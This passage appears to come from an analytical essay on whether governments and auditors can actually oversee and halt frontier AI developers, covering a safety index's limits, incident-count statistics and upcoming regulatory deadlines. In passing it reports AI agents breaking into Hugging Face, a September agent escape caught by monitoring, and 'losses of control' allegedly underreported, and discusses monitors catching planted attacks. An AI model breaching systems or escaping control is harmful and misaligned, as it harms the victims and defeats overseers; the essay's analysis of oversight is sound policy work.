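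The index has serious limits, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of them. It relies mainly on what companies disclose and can't verify their claims, so a careful but secretive company may get a bad grade. xAI fell from D to F in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The drop may partly reflect the missing survey, although the reviewers also saw no sign of a meaningful safety team. Evidence collection ended on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or the companies' later pauses.

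The institute isn't neutral about a halt either. It organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, and one of its reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Other ratings don't provide much of a check on the index. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from the ratings organisation SaferAI, so the two would tend to share any mistakes in those indicators.

Averaging is a reasonable way to compare companies but a poor way to judge whether anyone could stop one. A good whistleblower policy can raise a company's grade even if nobody outside the company could halt a training run. The marks in the scorecard above shouldn't be added up either, because an official with excellent access but no power to give an order still can't stop anything.

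### Unused powers and rising incident counts

The European Commission has never recalled a frontier model. This could mean that the threat of a recall makes developers careful, or that they don't believe the Commission would do it.

A quiet year does little to settle the question, as some invented numbers show. Suppose you think it equally likely that the power works and that it is empty. If it works, there is an 80% chance of a year without a recall, because companies mostly behave. If it is empty, the chance is 95%. After one quiet year, the probability that the power works is:

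0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95) = 46%

It started at 50%, so the quiet year barely matters. How companies respond when officials ask for something they don't want to give is more informative. On one day in June, Anthropic refused a request but obeyed an order, so the order's legal force probably made most of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have also answered the Commission's formal questions, which is modest evidence that the weakest of its powers works, but a recall would hurt the companies far more than answering questions.

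Incident counts are also hard to interpret. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a company discloses every incident it finds, reporting 30 one year and 60 the next. If its monitoring caught 20% of incidents in the first year and 60% in the second, the actual number fell from 150 to 100 even though the publicly reported number doubled.

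Outsiders could separate these effects if companies regularly tested their monitors with planted attacks and published the results. Anthropic has done this once, and its monitor reliably caught 8 of the 40 planted attacks. A company could use its catch rate to estimate how many real incidents it had missed, provided the planted attacks were about as hard to spot as the real ones. It should also publish how much it ran its agents, because doubling their use will probably lead to more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before.

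Planted attacks don't show whether a company discloses the incidents it knows about. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control it knew about. Whistleblowers and investigators with subpoenas can find a gap like this. CalMatters reports that California's advisers want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

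Who noticed an incident first may be a more useful measure than the total number of incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within minutes. If developers keep finding their own incidents before the victims do, their detection is probably improving, whether or not the total falls.

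### Dated tests

Several deadlines in the coming weeks will provide better evidence than another year of statements.

| Date | Event | Evidence that oversight works | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 7, 2026 | California's legislature returns | A bill with a shutdown power that binds during court review | Bills that only add reporting |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission decides whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic | It opens them and orders an evaluation of a model | It sends a further round of questions |
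| December 31, 2026 | Accord companies should have hired an external auditor | They name the auditor and publish what it can see | They announce a hire but no terms |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | A developer reports its next serious incident within 72 hours | The press reports it first |
| January 3, 2027 | Unpassed bills in Congress lapse | Sponsors reintroduce a shutdown bill and a committee schedules a vote | Nobody schedules one |
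| January 2027 | Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model | An outsider confirms that it met its safety goals, or it delays again | It starts on time and publishes no evidence |
| January 31, 2027 | Accord companies should have minimum standards, and aim to hold a board review | They publish the standards and any failures the boards found | They say only that the boards met |

Meeting the accord's deadlines is the easiest sign of oversight to imitate. According to CNA, the auditor is supposed to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from full access to a quarterly meeting. Meeting the December deadline would therefore be weak evidence that oversight works. Because hiring an auditor is not difficult, missing the deadline would be fairly strong evidence that the accord doesn't work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls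 the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies could answer some of those questions by publishing the auditors' contracts.

Events in Congress will be harder to interpret. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and has just won a seat in the House, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation, CalMatters reports. A new bill from him would show little by itself, since Congress already had several. Republican votes for a bill in committee would be more informative, because no shutdown law can pass without some Republican support.

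The most informative test would be a developer refusing something an official wants. This will probably happen eventually, but there is no date for it. If the official then issues an order, the developer obeys it, and an outsider confirms that the system has stopped, several of the indicators will be met at once. If the official backs down, the powers marked "present" in the scorecard will deserve less credit.
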